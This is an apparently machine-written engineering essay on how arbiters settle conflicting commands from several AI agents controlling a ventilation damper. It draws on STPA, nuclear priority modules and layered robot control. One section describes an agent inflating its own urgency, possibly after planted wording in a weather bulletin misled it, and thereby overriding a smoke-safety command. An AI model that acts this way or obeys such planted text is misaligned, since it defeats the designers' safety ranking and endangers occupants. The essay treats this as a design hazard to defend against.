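# Deciding which command prevails when several automated controllers disagree

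## How commands come to conflict, and how to find the conflicts first

Automated controllers often control the same thing. Two programs can adjust the same valve, write to the same database record or change the same cloud setting, and eventually they send commands that cannot all take effect or that are unsafe together. Engineers call this a conflict, and some rule determines the outcome even if nobody chose one. The problem is old in aviation, chemical plants and databases. It has come back because many controllers are now AI agents, which use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools or device interfaces, and developers increasingly run several side by side.

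The example used throughout is a ventilation damper, a movable plate inside an air duct that can be set from 0% (closed) to 100% (open). Three AI agents can command it. The energy agent requests 10%, because losing heated air from the building costs money. The air-quality agent requests 80%, because the room is full of people. The smoke agent requests 0% when its detectors pick up smoke, and otherwise reports that it has no demand. Each agent renews its message every 20 seconds, and in a fire the damper must act within 30 seconds. These figures are illustrative.

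Control engineers describe each agent as part of a loop. A controller (here an agent) sends commands to an actuator (the damper), which changes a process (the air in the building), and sensors report the result back to the controller. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) argues that every controller also needs a model of its process, even one as small as a thermostat's, which contains the current temperature, the target and a few rules for how the temperature changes. Many accidents follow when the model stops matching the process. This can easily happen when agents share an actuator. If the energy agent sets the damper to 10% and another agent moves it a few seconds later, the energy agent will keep planning around a 10% opening unless it reads the damper's position.

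An arbiter is a component that receives the competing commands and passes on the one that prevails. The damper does not have one yet.

### What the damper does without an arbiter

A damper that moves to the position given in the latest message follows the rule that the last command wins, even if nobody wrote that rule down.

Suppose the energy agent sends its command at second 0 of each 20-second cycle and the air-quality agent at second 7. If the damper moves instantly, it stands at 10% for 7 seconds and at 80% for 13, an average opening of 55.5%, which neither agent commanded. Now suppose the energy agent restarts and then sends at second 12. Its command holds for 15 seconds of every 20 and the air-quality agent's for 5, so the average opening falls to 27.5%, about half what it was, even though neither agent's goals, readings or settings have changed.

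This is dangerous in a fire. With the first timing, if the smoke agent sends 0% at second 13, the damper closes well within the deadline. But the energy agent opens it to 10% at second 20, the air-quality agent opens it to 80% at second 27, and the smoke agent closes it again at second 33. The damper is shut for only 7 seconds in every 20, yet it would pass a test that checked only whether it closed within 30 seconds.

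A real motor makes matters worse because it takes time to move the damper. At eight percentage points a second, the damper could close from 80% in ten seconds if nothing interfered. Under the last-command-wins rule, it settles into a cycle in which it never fully closes. It rises from 10% to 58% while the air-quality agent's command stands, falls to 2% while the smoke agent's does, and then opens again.

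Software agents that share data behave in the same way. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had four language-model agents write to one shared entry at the same time, keeping only the last write. In all 20 trials, some agents' work vanished without an error message. Khan also notes that three common frameworks for building such systems, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, do not represent which agent owns a piece of shared data. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that none of the long-term memory designs it surveys specifies what happens when two agents assert incompatible values for the same item, and that the standards for connecting agents leave the question to each application.

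Keeping every command does little to resolve conflicts. When Khan preserved every agent's contribution to a single shared text, all of the resulting texts contradicted themselves, compared with 85.6% when later writes replaced earlier ones. For a damper, keeping every command isn't possible, because it can hold only one position at a time.

The second is to refuse every command that conflicts with another. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, compared this with acting on requests in order of arrival, using simple scripted agents that moved around a grid. They replayed the same six requests in all 720 possible orders. Arrival order led to four different outcomes when agents competed for a square and six when they moved in a chain, while refusal gave the same outcome whatever the order. But refusal also kept more agents from reaching their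 goals. With six agents at a doorway, 31.25% succeeded, compared with 89.58% under arrival order. A damper that refused all conflicting commands would stay in the position it was in when the fire began.

### Redundant and specialised controllers

Suppose the building has three smoke agents, each with its own detector in the same duct. They are redundant controllers, meaning they have the same job, so one can stand in for another or check it. If two command 0% and the third reports no smoke, at least one is wrong, and the disagreement is evidence of a fault.

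The energy agent and the air-quality agent are specialised controllers with different jobs, but both send commands to the same actuator. Those commands can conflict even when both controllers are working correctly.

Taking the middle of three values works well when the controllers are trying to answer the same question, but badly when they have different jobs. If the three smoke agents send 0%, 0% and 80%, the middle value is 0%, and the faulty agent does no harm. If the smoke, energy and air-quality agents send 0%, 10% and 80%, the middle value is 10%, so the damper stays partly open in a fire even though all three agents have done their jobs. Specialised controllers need a decision about whose job matters more at the moment, which can't be made by counting their commands.

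Recent smart-home designs with AI agents tend to use specialised agents. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and Zhang, 2026) runs a small set of agents with separate roles on a home hub, and *S5-SHB Agent* (2026) describes a system whose agents can send different commands to the same device. If a design instead uses redundant agents, such as three copies of one language model, they may all misread the same odd sensor value in the same way. This is an example of common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together.

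### Commands that are safe singly and unsafe together

The damper commands are in direct conflict. They all target the same actuator, so a program can detect the conflict by comparing them. Other conflicts involve different actuators, and comparing commands will not reveal them.

*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) collects household cases. In one, a heater warms a room past the temperature at which a motorised window opens, the window cools the room, and the heater starts again. In another, an energy-saving rule switches off a smart plug at night, which cuts power to the security camera. The devices affect each other through the room's air in the first case and through the wiring in the second. In the damper's building, the smoke agent might close the duct while another agent runs the fan at full speed. Either command could be sensible alone, but together they drive air against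 a closed damper.

A single controller can produce the same kind of trouble with two actuators. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* describe a chemical reactor in which a catalyst produces heat and water removes it. Closing the water valve is hazardous only when the catalyst valve is open. Safety depends on both valves' positions and on the order in which they move.

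AI agents are often linked by information. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that run packaged software. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version. A second had to create a trial copy of one of those services, which would later take some live traffic. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed. At 4.5 seconds the second agent read the faulty version number, and at 6.1 seconds it created the copy with that version. At 8.2 seconds the first agent repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the copy was still running the faulty version.

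If the two agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have been sound. The second agent's mistake began with what it read, and the two never wrote to the same object, so the common precaution of giving each agent its own area to write in would not have helped. On ten tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed to make agents interfere with one another, agents without any coordination passed 13% of trials.

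Both patterns also occur in older industries. Leveson cites the French researcher Jacques Leplat's distinction between overlap areas, where two controllers act on the same thing, and boundary areas, where their separate processes meet. Leplat cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of shared activity, although those areas made up only a small part of the work. The study covered one industry some decades ago, and the percentage will not carry over to AI agents, but the finding is a good reason to look for conflicts in shared areas first.

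In the 2002 mid-air collision over southern Germany, an airborne collision-avoidance system and a ground controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed the system and the other followed the controller. According to Leveson, the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source.

### Finding the conflicts on paper

Waiting for conflicts to show up in operation is a poor way to find them. Besides their scripted tests, Chen and colleagues examined 30 archived runs with real language models. In the part of the record they could reconstruct, they found 5,379 proposed actions but no case of two agents validly competing for the same place, so a bad rule for resolving such conflicts could have gone unnoticed.

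System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to look for conflicts between commands before they occur. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps: name the losses and hazards to prevent, draw the control structure, identify the commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. Aviation and other high-risk industries use STPA, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI, as in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) and, for the most capable models, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). For someone who has to settle disputes between controllers, the method can be reduced to the following procedure.

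1. Draw who can command what. Put controllers above the things they control, with commands as downward arrows and feedback as upward ones. The drawing alone may expose a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to one component with no means of detecting it. Leveson and Thomas do not treat parallel controllers as a mistake in themselves. Several operators who can each abort an operation directly will act faster than a chain of command. The price is that each may assume another has already acted.

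2. List every route to each actuator, including those that bypass the arbiter. On an aircraft, pilots can brake by hand without going through the automatic brake controller. One of the handbook's scenarios has the automatic controller send a correct brake command to no effect, because an earlier command had switched the brakes to the alternate mode. The damper might have a technician's wall panel wired straight to its motor, or a manufacturer's phone app. An arbiter settles only the disputes that pass through it.

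3. For each pair of commands, ask what happens if both take effect, if neither does, and if the wrong one does. Ask about timing too, since a safe command can come too early or too late, or stop too soon.

4. Record the deadline and the default action. The deadline is the time by which some command must have prevailed. The default action is what the actuator does if none has.

The second step needs a supplement because a control structure shows who can command and inform whom but, as Leveson and Thomas point out, does not normally capture purely physical relations such as nearness. It would miss the camera on the smart plug. Marghalani and colleagues recorded physical causes and effects in a graph, for example that a robot vacuum sets off the motion sensor in the hall. They then gave the graph to a language model to help it find conflicts among 203 rules in 70 apartments. The model's F1 score,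 which accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.59 to 0.79 with the graph, and to 0.95 when a few worked examples were added. For a single damper, a handwritten list of what else the duct supplies and what else shares the damper's power is enough.

The third step grows quickly as controllers and commands are added. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, extended STPA to teams of controllers by tabulating unsafe combinations of commands. Two controllers that can each give or withhold two commands produce 16 combinations, and the order in which the commands start and stop adds eight more cases. Ten agents with one command each produce 1,024 combinations but only 45 pairs, so checking pairs is more practical, though it can miss a danger that requires three commands at once. Kopeikin's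 later MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), used an algorithm to keep the full set of combinations manageable. When applied to crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, the method found causes that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. Placke, Thomas and Suo (2015), in *Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA*, had already found conflicts among a car's brake, engine and cruise controls without listing every scenario.

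Pairs are enough for the damper. The table includes the wall panel, which the second step revealed, and assumes that stale air becomes a problem after ten minutes.

| Pair of commands | Both reach the damper | Neither takes effect | The wrong one takes effect | Deadline | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy 10%, air quality 80% | It swings between the two | It closes, and the air slowly goes stale | Stale air in a full room, or lost heat from an empty one | 10 minutes | Close |
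| Energy 10%, smoke 0% | It keeps reopening to 10% | It closes | Some smoke gets through | 30 seconds | Close |
| Air quality 80%, smoke 0% | It keeps reopening to 80% | It closes | Smoke spreads | 30 seconds | Close |
| Wall panel 100%, smoke 0% | The later one wins, outside the arbiter's view | It closes | Smoke spreads while the arbiter's log shows a closed damper | 30 seconds | Close |

In the first row, which command is wrong depends on whether anyone is in the room. Leveson and Thomas insist that an entry state the circumstances that make a command unsafe, because designers would never have included a command that was always unsafe.

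The arbiter has less time than the deadline column shows. If smoke reaches the detector just after the smoke agent has sent a routine message, up to 20 of the 30 seconds pass before the agent sends its next one. That can leave about 10 seconds for the arbiter to decide, whatever rule it follows, and for the damper to move.

The default action is the same in every row because the damper receives nothing, whichever dispute caused the silence. Closing is right in a fire and tolerable for a few minutes otherwise. The damper should wait more than 20 seconds before it starts to close, or one slightly late message will shut it. The wait and the closing movement must together fit within the 30-second fire deadline. The slow motor described earlier needs ten seconds to close the damper from 80%, so no waiting time meets both conditions. A motor that closes a fully open damper in four seconds would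 allow a 25-second wait. The default may differ for other actuators. For example, a disputed database record can usually keep its old value.

A default action also covers fewer failures than people tend to expect. If the smoke agent crashes while the other two keep sending, some command still prevails every few seconds and the default never starts. The arbiter has to check separately for missing messages from the smoke agent, which is why that agent should report even when it has no demand.

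The remaining step is to ask how each bad entry could come about. The cause need not be a faulty agent. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts the possible causes into four classes, including safe commands that are not carried out properly. The smoke agent's 0% under the last-command-wins rule belongs to that class. The agent read its detectors correctly and sent the right command in time, so a review of the agent alone would have found nothing to fix.

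### Five rules and two questions

Once the table is filled in, the designer can choose a rule deliberately. Under fixed priority, the arbiter ranks the controllers in advance and passes on the command of the highest-ranked one that has issued one. Under layering, simpler controllers run all the time and others override them in particular circumstances. Under voting, redundant controllers each submit a command, and the arbiter passes on either the one that enough of them support or the middle value. Under designated authority, only one controller at a time may command the actuator, and a set procedure transfers that right to another. Under escalation, a person settles the dispute, and the actuator needs a safe action to perform until that person decides.

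For all five, the questions are whether one fault can make the rule fail and whether the rule can get stuck, for instance in a deadlock, where each controller waits for something another holds.

The last-command-wins rule lets a faulty controller override a correct one. If a software error made an air-quality agent command the damper to 80% open every second, the damper would stay open almost continuously, and the smoke agent's correct command would last a second at most. The rule does have the advantage that no controller ever waits for another. But the damper can keep swinging between positions for as long as the agents disagree, which in a fire is no better than not moving.

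## Ranking the controllers in a fixed order

Under fixed priority, a controller can't override a higher-ranked one by sending commands more often, because the arbiter chooses by rank. If the smoke agent ranks above the air-quality agent, a faulty air-quality agent that requests 80% every second has no effect while the smoke agent commands 0%.

The arbiter repeats four steps in every cycle, which for the damper can last one second.

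1. Take the latest message from each controller.
2. Discard any message that has expired.
3. Go down the ranking and pass on the first command found. A report of no demand is not a command, so the arbiter moves on to the next controller.
4. If no command remains, send the default action.

Mobile robots often use a similar procedure, as O'Reilly (2005) explains in *Control Arbitration*. Each behaviour, a small program with one aim such as avoiding walls, sets a flag to request control, and the arbiter carries out the command from the highest-ranked behaviour whose flag is set. With a flag, the behaviour doesn't have to repeat its command or send another to cancel it. But a flag can stay set after its program crashes, so messages that expire are safer for the damper.

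The agents send every 20 seconds, so a message has to stay valid a little longer than that. Twenty-four seconds works with the fast motor described earlier, which closes a fully open damper in four seconds. If all three agents stop sending just as a fire starts, the last message expires within 24 seconds, the arbiter reacts within one more, and the damper is shut within 29 seconds of the fire starting. The damper also needs its own timer in case the arbiter fails. Because the arbiter sends every second, that timer can be as short as five seconds.

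### The damper with a ranking

Suppose the smoke agent ranks first, the air-quality agent second and the energy agent third. They still send their messages at seconds 13, 7 and 0 of each 20-second cycle, and the smoke agent detects a fire in time for its message at second 13.

| Second | Event | Prevailing command | Damper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Energy agent sends 10%; smoke agent has no demand | Air quality, 80% | 80% open |
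| 13 | Smoke agent sends 0% | Smoke, 0% | Shut by second 18 |
| 20 | Energy agent sends 10% | Smoke, 0% | Shut |
| 27 | Air-quality agent sends 80% | Smoke, 0% | Shut |
| 33 | Smoke agent renews 0%, then crashes | Smoke, 0% | Shut |
| 57 | Smoke agent's last message expires | Air quality, 80% | Opens during the fire |

For most of this run, the ranking fixes the problems with the last-command-wins rule. Before the fire, the damper stays at 80% instead of swinging, and it would stay there even if the energy agent restarted and sent its commands at a different second. After second 18, the damper stays shut instead of reopening twice in every cycle.

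The last row shows why the arbiter has to check separately for missing messages from the smoke agent. It should treat a missing message as a command to close the damper. If the agent crashes on an ordinary day, the damper will also shut and the air will go stale in about ten minutes, so the arbiter should raise an alarm when it closes the damper for this reason.

Ranking the controllers doesn't shorten the system's other delays. In the worst case, the smoke agent's command comes 20 seconds after the smoke, and the arbiter may add another second. The fast motor would close the damper from 80% open by about second 24, but the slow one would finish at second 31 and miss the deadline.

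The energy agent's command takes effect only when both of the other agents report no demand. If the air-quality agent always reported a demand, the energy agent's commands would never take effect, a condition called starvation. The same procedure works with more controllers, and one smart-home design ranks ten AI agents.

### Priority modules in nuclear plants

In a nuclear plant, one valve may receive commands from an automatic safety system, a backup of a different design, the ordinary process controls and the operators. A priority module selects which command the valve follows. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's interim guidance DI&C-ISG-04, *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2007), sets out what the agency's staff would accept from such a module.

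The guidance gives the highest priority to commands that put equipment into a safe state. Even from a safety system, a command that only cancels the safe state and does not itself support a safety function ranks lower, and other commands may override it. The NRC intends this rule for cases where a fault makes the main safety system wrongly force equipment out of its safe state. For the damper, the smoke agent's 0% command should have the highest priority, but its command to reopen should not.

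The module must also prevent anything outside its own safety division (its separate set of safety equipment) from interrupting a protective action once it has begun. Tesfaye (2007), in *Draft RAIs for AV42 Module TR*, a list of NRC questions about one such module, quotes the industry standard behind this requirement. Under that standard, the equipment must not return to normal by itself when the signal that started the action goes away, and a person must return it deliberately.

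Suppose the smoke agent commands 0% at second 13, then reports no demand at second 33 because the smoke near its detector has thinned briefly. The four steps would reopen the damper to 80%. To prevent this, the arbiter needs a latch, a stored flag that is set when a protective closing begins and holds the damper at 0% until a person resets it. The latch would also have kept the damper shut after the crash in the table. If the smoke agent crashes before the fire, the latch isn't set, so the arbiter still has to treat silence as a command to close.

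Tesfaye asks whether the module stores commands it could not carry out, and whether an old one could move the equipment when the safety command is reset. For example, if a damper arbiter kept the air-quality agent's 80% request from before the fire, it might open the damper as soon as someone pressed the reset button. Expiry limits this risk because no stored command can be more than 24 seconds old.

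Independence matters most in choosing the hardware. A backup safety system is useful only if it still works when the main digital system fails, so the NRC wants any module that combines the two systems' commands to work whatever state the digital system is in. The module should not run on software that could fail from the same cause as the digital system.

AREVA NP's *AV42 Priority Actuation and Control Module Topical Report* (2006) describes a reactor supplier's module designed to keep ordinary plant equipment from interfering with safety commands. Each actuator has its own module. Safety commands arrive over dedicated wires and pass only through logic gates, while a separate controller on the module handles messages from the ordinary plant network. The safety function needs no input from that controller. AREVA NP also reports tests in which faulty signals from ordinary equipment could not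 disturb the safety functions.

In Tesfaye's draft questions, the NRC's reviewers noted that the report did not give the number of inputs and outputs, and that one passage implied that ordinary, non-safety software did some of the ranking. These were early requests for information and do not show that the module was defective, but they are good questions to ask about any arbiter. If the damper's arbiter runs on the same home hub as the three agents, a hub crash stops all four. A small separate circuit at the damper would keep working.

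In *Priority design of safety related component control for autonomous operation in NPP* (2021), Kim and Park consider an AI system that would start up and shut down a Korean reactor. They propose connecting it to the plant's existing priority module at the lowest rank, so that any command from a protection system overrides it. They argue that existing safety analyses assume the worst failure of the ordinary controls, and that this assumption covers the AI system's failures. The argument is qualitative and depends on the protection systems working, but it does not require proof that the AI system behaves well.

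The NRC's guidance is not a regulation, and applicants may propose other methods. The revised version, *DI&C-ISG-04* (2009), left the demands on priority modules essentially unchanged. Sydnor (2013), in *Status of Durable Guidance concerning ISG4*, describes the agency's plan to move the material into an industry standard and a regulatory guide, which would be more lasting. The NRC published the guide in July 2023 as *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), endorsing the 2016 edition of the standard with some exceptions. According to the NRC's draft of the guide (2022), the standard has a clause on ranking commands from safety and ordinary devices but does not specify whether a separate device must do the ranking. The 2023 announcement does not mention DI&C-ISG-04, so anyone licensing a module would need to ask the NRC which text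 it will apply.

### Testing every case

According to the guidance, the designer should test a priority module on every possible combination of inputs and check every output. If the module has memory, the designer must also test every possible sequence of inputs.

With *n* on/off inputs, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each additional input doubles the number of tests. The times below assume 1,000 tests a second.

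| On/off inputs | Combinations | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

The number of possible input sequences grows even faster. A module with four inputs has 16 input combinations but 16⁵, or 1,048,576, sequences of five, which is as many as the combinations of 20 inputs. It has about 1.1 trillion sequences of ten.

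Idaho National Laboratory's *Specification of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study* (2024) notes that testing every combination has never proved practical for a typical control device, although many of the combinations are not unique. The NRC accepts either complete testing or diversity (the use of different designs) as grounds for no longer considering common-cause failures in a device's software. Priority modules are better candidates for complete testing than most devices because they perform so few functions. The NRC's *Submittal of ANP-10310P, Rev. 2* (2013) records that the designers of the U.S. EPR reactor submitted a method for testing every combination on its priority module.

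A technician could check every case for the damper's arbiter by hand in an afternoon if the arbiter accepts only one command from each agent. Each agent then presents one of three conditions: its command, no demand, or no valid message. Three agents give 27 combinations. The reset button, pressed or not, doubles this to 54, and the latch, set or not, doubles it again to 108.

That count assumes that the latch is the arbiter's only memory. The timers that decide when a message has expired are also memory, so they belong in separate units, one for each agent, that send the ranking logic only which of the three conditions holds. The designer can then test the timers separately. A tester who suspected other memory would have to try sequences, and 54 combinations make about 459 million sequences of five, which would take more than five days to test at 1,000 sequences a second. The NRC allows an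 applicant to omit impractical sequences if the applicant identifies them and justifies the omission. A circuit diagram showing that the latch is the only stored value would be a reasonable start to that justification.

This test cannot be used on an arbiter that accepts free text from its agents, because there is no complete list of inputs. However, a fixed list need not be very restrictive. If the air-quality and energy agents could each choose any setting from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, the number of cases would rise from 108 to 2,028, which a computer could run in about two seconds.

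A perfect test result shows that the arbiter applies its ranking correctly. It can't show that the ranking is right.

### When no position is always safe

The scheme assumes that someone can identify the safe state, which is not possible for some equipment. The NRC gives the example of an isolation valve in a line that supplies emergency cooling water. The valve must be open in some circumstances to let water through, and closed in others to seal the building around the reactor. In its guidance, the NRC leaves the ranking in such cases to experts on the plant and requires the applicant to explain the reasoning in detail.

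The same problem can arise with a damper. Suppose its duct connects several rooms and leads to an exhaust fan, and the building gains an extraction agent that commands the damper to 100% open to draw smoke out. The damper should open if the fire is in its own room, so that the fan can remove the smoke, but close if the fire is elsewhere, to keep smoke from entering. Whichever of the smoke and extraction agents ranks higher, the damper will do the wrong thing in some fires.

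One response is for the arbiter to keep two rankings and use a sensor to choose between them. It puts the extraction agent first when the fire is in the room and the smoke agent first when the fire is elsewhere. This helps only if the sensor is accurate enough, and the accuracy required can be surprisingly high.

In an invented example, 30 of 100 fires are in the room and 70 are elsewhere. Wrongly closing the damper does 1 unit of harm, and wrongly opening it does 10. A fixed ranking that always closes the damper is wrong in the 30 fires in the room, for a total of 30 units. A sensor that is right 95% of the time wrongly opens the damper in 3.5 of the fires elsewhere and wrongly closes it in 1.5 of those in the room, for a total of 36.5 units. The sensor does more harm even though it makes 5 mistakes rather than 30. It would have to be right about 96% of the time to match the fixed ranking.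 A designer can do the same calculation with real figures.

Letting the ranking change also makes behaviour harder to predict. O'Reilly warns that such schemes are tricky to debug, and that the designer must prevent ties in rank and watch for conditions that reorder the controllers in a cycle. A sensor that wavered between two readings would swing the damper back and forth, as the last-command-wins rule did. The arbiter could avoid this by fixing the ranking at the first clear reading and keeping it until a person intervenes. If there is no clear reading, it should use a ranking chosen beforehand. O'Reilly cites the roboticist Joseph Jones, who thinks a fixed ranking can almost always work if the designer divides up the problem well.

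Another approach is to rank commands instead of their sources. Kim and Park do this for the two protection systems in the Korean design, neither of which outranks the other. Engineers decide which state takes precedence for each component, and a command for that state prevails whichever system sent it. For the damper, "close" might always beat "open". This settles disputes between equally trusted controllers without anyone judging which is right, and it is easy to test. But it needs a preferred state for each component, and the isolation valve has none. It also gives the top rank to any controller that can send the preferred command. If the energy agent were free to send 0%, a fault in it could cut off the room's air.

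Ranking by command therefore works well for equipment that has a safe state. Ranking by situation is worth its complexity only if the sensor is very reliable. Where neither is good enough, it may be better to change the equipment. For example, if a separate extraction duct with its own damper were added, the original damper would close in every fire and the new one would open only when the fire is in the room.

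### When an agent calls its own command urgent

If AI agents rate the urgency of their own commands, a less important command can prevail. Suppose each agent rates its urgency from 1 to 10 and the highest rating wins. The smoke agent detects moderate smoke and gives its command to set the damper to 0% open a rating of 9. The energy agent has just read a weather bulletin warning of "extreme" cold, and it gives its command to set the damper to 10% open a rating of 10. The energy agent's command wins, so the damper opens slightly during a fire.

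The energy agent could have made an honest mistake. Someone could also have planted the wording in the bulletin to mislead it, or developers who tuned it to save heat could have accidentally taught it that high ratings get results. In each case the agent has set its own rank, so the designer's ranking no longer protects anything.

The arbiter should take an agent's rank from its identity and accept only commands on a fixed list. The NRC's guidance has similar rules for communication with safety equipment, and these rules also apply to priority modules. Messages must have a predefined format, and safety logic must never use data from a message it does not recognise. Tesfaye distinguishes a message's validity, meaning that it belongs to the legitimate set, from its authenticity, meaning that it came from the expected place on the network.

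The damper needs both authentication and a fixed list of permitted commands. Without authentication, the energy agent could send a valid 0% command in the smoke agent's name. Even an authenticated smoke agent could use its top rank to hold the damper open at 80% if the list didn't limit its commands. Each agent could have its own wire or cryptographic key, which the arbiter would use to look up the agent's rank and permitted commands. Each message also needs a sequence number so that the arbiter can reject old messages that are sent again. An agent may attach an explanation for people to read later, but the arbiter should ignore it.

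These checks can't verify that a command is correct. A smoke agent that mistakes steam for smoke will still shut the damper, and its message will pass every check. The fixed list only limits the harm to what an unnecessary closure can cause.

Agents built on language models can coordinate using a fixed message format. In *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated robot arms controlled by language models of differing ability. Each arm reported its intended action and any constraints in a set format, and a program with fixed rules stopped the arms whose actions conflicted. The arms succeeded about as often as arms that negotiated in ordinary language, with less than a seventieth of the communication.

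The experiment did not test false claims of urgency. Each arm declared its own constraints, so a false declaration could have misled the program. The arms also began to move while they were reporting, and the program stopped them afterwards. That may be acceptable for a slow arm, but if an action can't be undone, such as deleting a record, the arbiter has to decide before the action starts.

A low-ranked agent sometimes has an urgent reason for its command. On a freezing night, for example, the energy agent may be right that cold air from the duct is about to burst a water pipe. The designer can provide for this by adding a frost command that ranks below smoke and above air quality. The arbiter accepts this command only when a thermometer on the pipe, wired directly to the arbiter, reads below 2°C, so the energy agent can't get the higher rank just by claiming that the pipe is cold.

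## Layering controllers so that some override others

Layering lets one controller replace or block a particular signal of another while everything else keeps running, whereas a ranked list selects one complete command. The roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced the best-known version of layering, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986).

Brooks divided a robot's abilities into levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects. At level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. He listed five more levels, up to reasoning about how objects behave, but had built only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2. He debugged level 0 first and did not change it afterwards. Each new layer could read signals from the layers below and replace some of them. The lower layers kept running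 without information about the layers above.

### Suppression and inhibition

Each layer consists of small programs, or modules, that run in parallel and send each other messages over connections Brooks calls wires. A module keeps only the latest message on each input and doesn't acknowledge receipt, so messages often get lost.

One module can override another by suppression or inhibition. In suppression, a wire from the overriding module ends at the other module's input. A message on this wire replaces the usual input and blocks messages from the usual sender for a set time. In inhibition, the wire ends at the other module's output, and a message on it blocks that output for a set time without replacing it.

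Suppose the robot is wandering under levels 0 and 1, and a box stands ahead of it, slightly to the left.

1. The Sonar module turns its readings into a map of nearby obstacles.
2. The Feelforce module treats each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away. It adds up the forces and sends the total to Runaway, a level 0 module, and Avoid, a level 1 module.
3. Runaway finds the force large enough to matter and sends the Turn module a command to move away from the box.
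4. Avoid combines the force with the heading that the Wander module chose a few seconds earlier. The result would take the robot past the box on the right, and Avoid sends it to Turn.
5. Avoid's message travels on a suppressing wire, so it replaces Runaway's command at Turn's input and keeps out Runaway's later commands until the timer ends.
6. Turn rotates the robot and hands over to the Forward module, which drives it. Turn ignores all new commands until the movement is over.
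7. A person steps in front of the robot. Runaway and Avoid may both respond, but Turn ignores them. The Collide module detects something dead ahead and sends a halt signal to Forward on a separate wire, and the robot stops.
8. Forward reports that the robot is idle, which makes Turn ready for another command.

Avoid took over only one input of one module, whereas the winner in a ranked list controls the whole actuator. Avoid never switched Runaway off, and if Avoid had stopped sending, Runaway's next command would have reached Turn once the timer ended. Avoid also had no effect on the halt wire.

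Level 2 works even less like a ranked list. Its route planner replaces Wander's headings with its own and sends them to Avoid, which still adjusts them to steer around obstacles, so all three layers can affect a single movement. Level 2 also uses inhibition, blocking Wander's output to keep the robot still while it looks for a corridor to explore.

### Which layer has priority

The word "higher" causes confusion here. The highest controller's command takes priority in a ranked list. Higher layers also override lower ones in Brooks's robot, but collision avoidance is the bottom layer, so a command to wander overrides a command to run away at the input to the Turn module.

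The robot is still reasonably safe, for two reasons. Avoid uses the same obstacle forces as Runaway, so its commands normally steer clear of obstacles too, and no higher layer has a wire that can block the halt signal. The order of the layers doesn't provide this safety, and a designer who copied only that order would let the less important controllers override the safety controller. Checking which wires can block each safety signal is a more useful way to judge a layered design than checking which layer is on top.

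### When an upper layer fails

Brooks claimed that layering makes a robot robust. A higher layer can override a lower one only by sending replacement data, so if it produces nothing in time, the lower layers still behave sensibly, though with less competence. *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates* (Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney, 1999) describes something similar in animals. A cat or rat without its cerebral cortex still searches for food and fights or escapes when attacked, though clumsily. Because removing a layer only silences it, these experiments provide no evidence about a layer that stays active and sends wrong commands.

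The damper shows how much this matters. Suppose the smoke agent is the bottom layer, the air-quality agent is above it, and each message from the air-quality agent suppresses the smoke agent's commands for 24 seconds. This example leaves out the energy agent and uses the fast motor, which closes the damper from 80% in 3.2 seconds. Like Avoid, a working air-quality agent takes the danger into account, by reading the smoke detectors and sending 0% instead of 80% when there is smoke.

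In the silent failure, the air-quality agent sends 80% at second 7 and then crashes. Smoke reaches the detectors at second 8. The smoke agent sends 0% at second 13, but the suppression lasts until second 31, so the message has no effect. Its next message, at second 33, takes effect. The damper is shut just after second 36, about 28 seconds after the smoke arrived and within the 30-second deadline.

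That was partly luck, because if a smoke message arrives just before the suppression ends, the next one comes 20 seconds later, and the damper could take about 47 seconds to shut. If the smoke agent repeated its command every second during a fire, the worst case would be about 28 seconds. Brooks's claim therefore holds for silent failures only if the timers are short enough and the lower layer repeats its commands often enough to meet the deadline.

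Now suppose the air-quality agent misinterprets the smoke reading and keeps sending 80% every 20 seconds. Each message starts a new 24-second suppression before the previous one ends, so the smoke agent's repeated commands are all blocked and the damper stays 80% open for the whole fire. This is worse than having no arbiter, because the last-command-wins rule would have shut the damper for part of each cycle. Under the fixed ranking, the fault would have done no harm.

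The remedy is to connect a smoke detector directly to the motor that closes the damper, like the halt wire, so that no agent can suppress the detector's signal. That signal then always outranks the others, so a safe layered design ends up containing a small ranked list.

### Runtime assurance

A later approach, runtime assurance, reverses the direction of the override. The system normally runs under a capable controller that engineers have not been able to verify. A monitor watches the system's state, and a simple, thoroughly checked controller takes over when the system nears danger.

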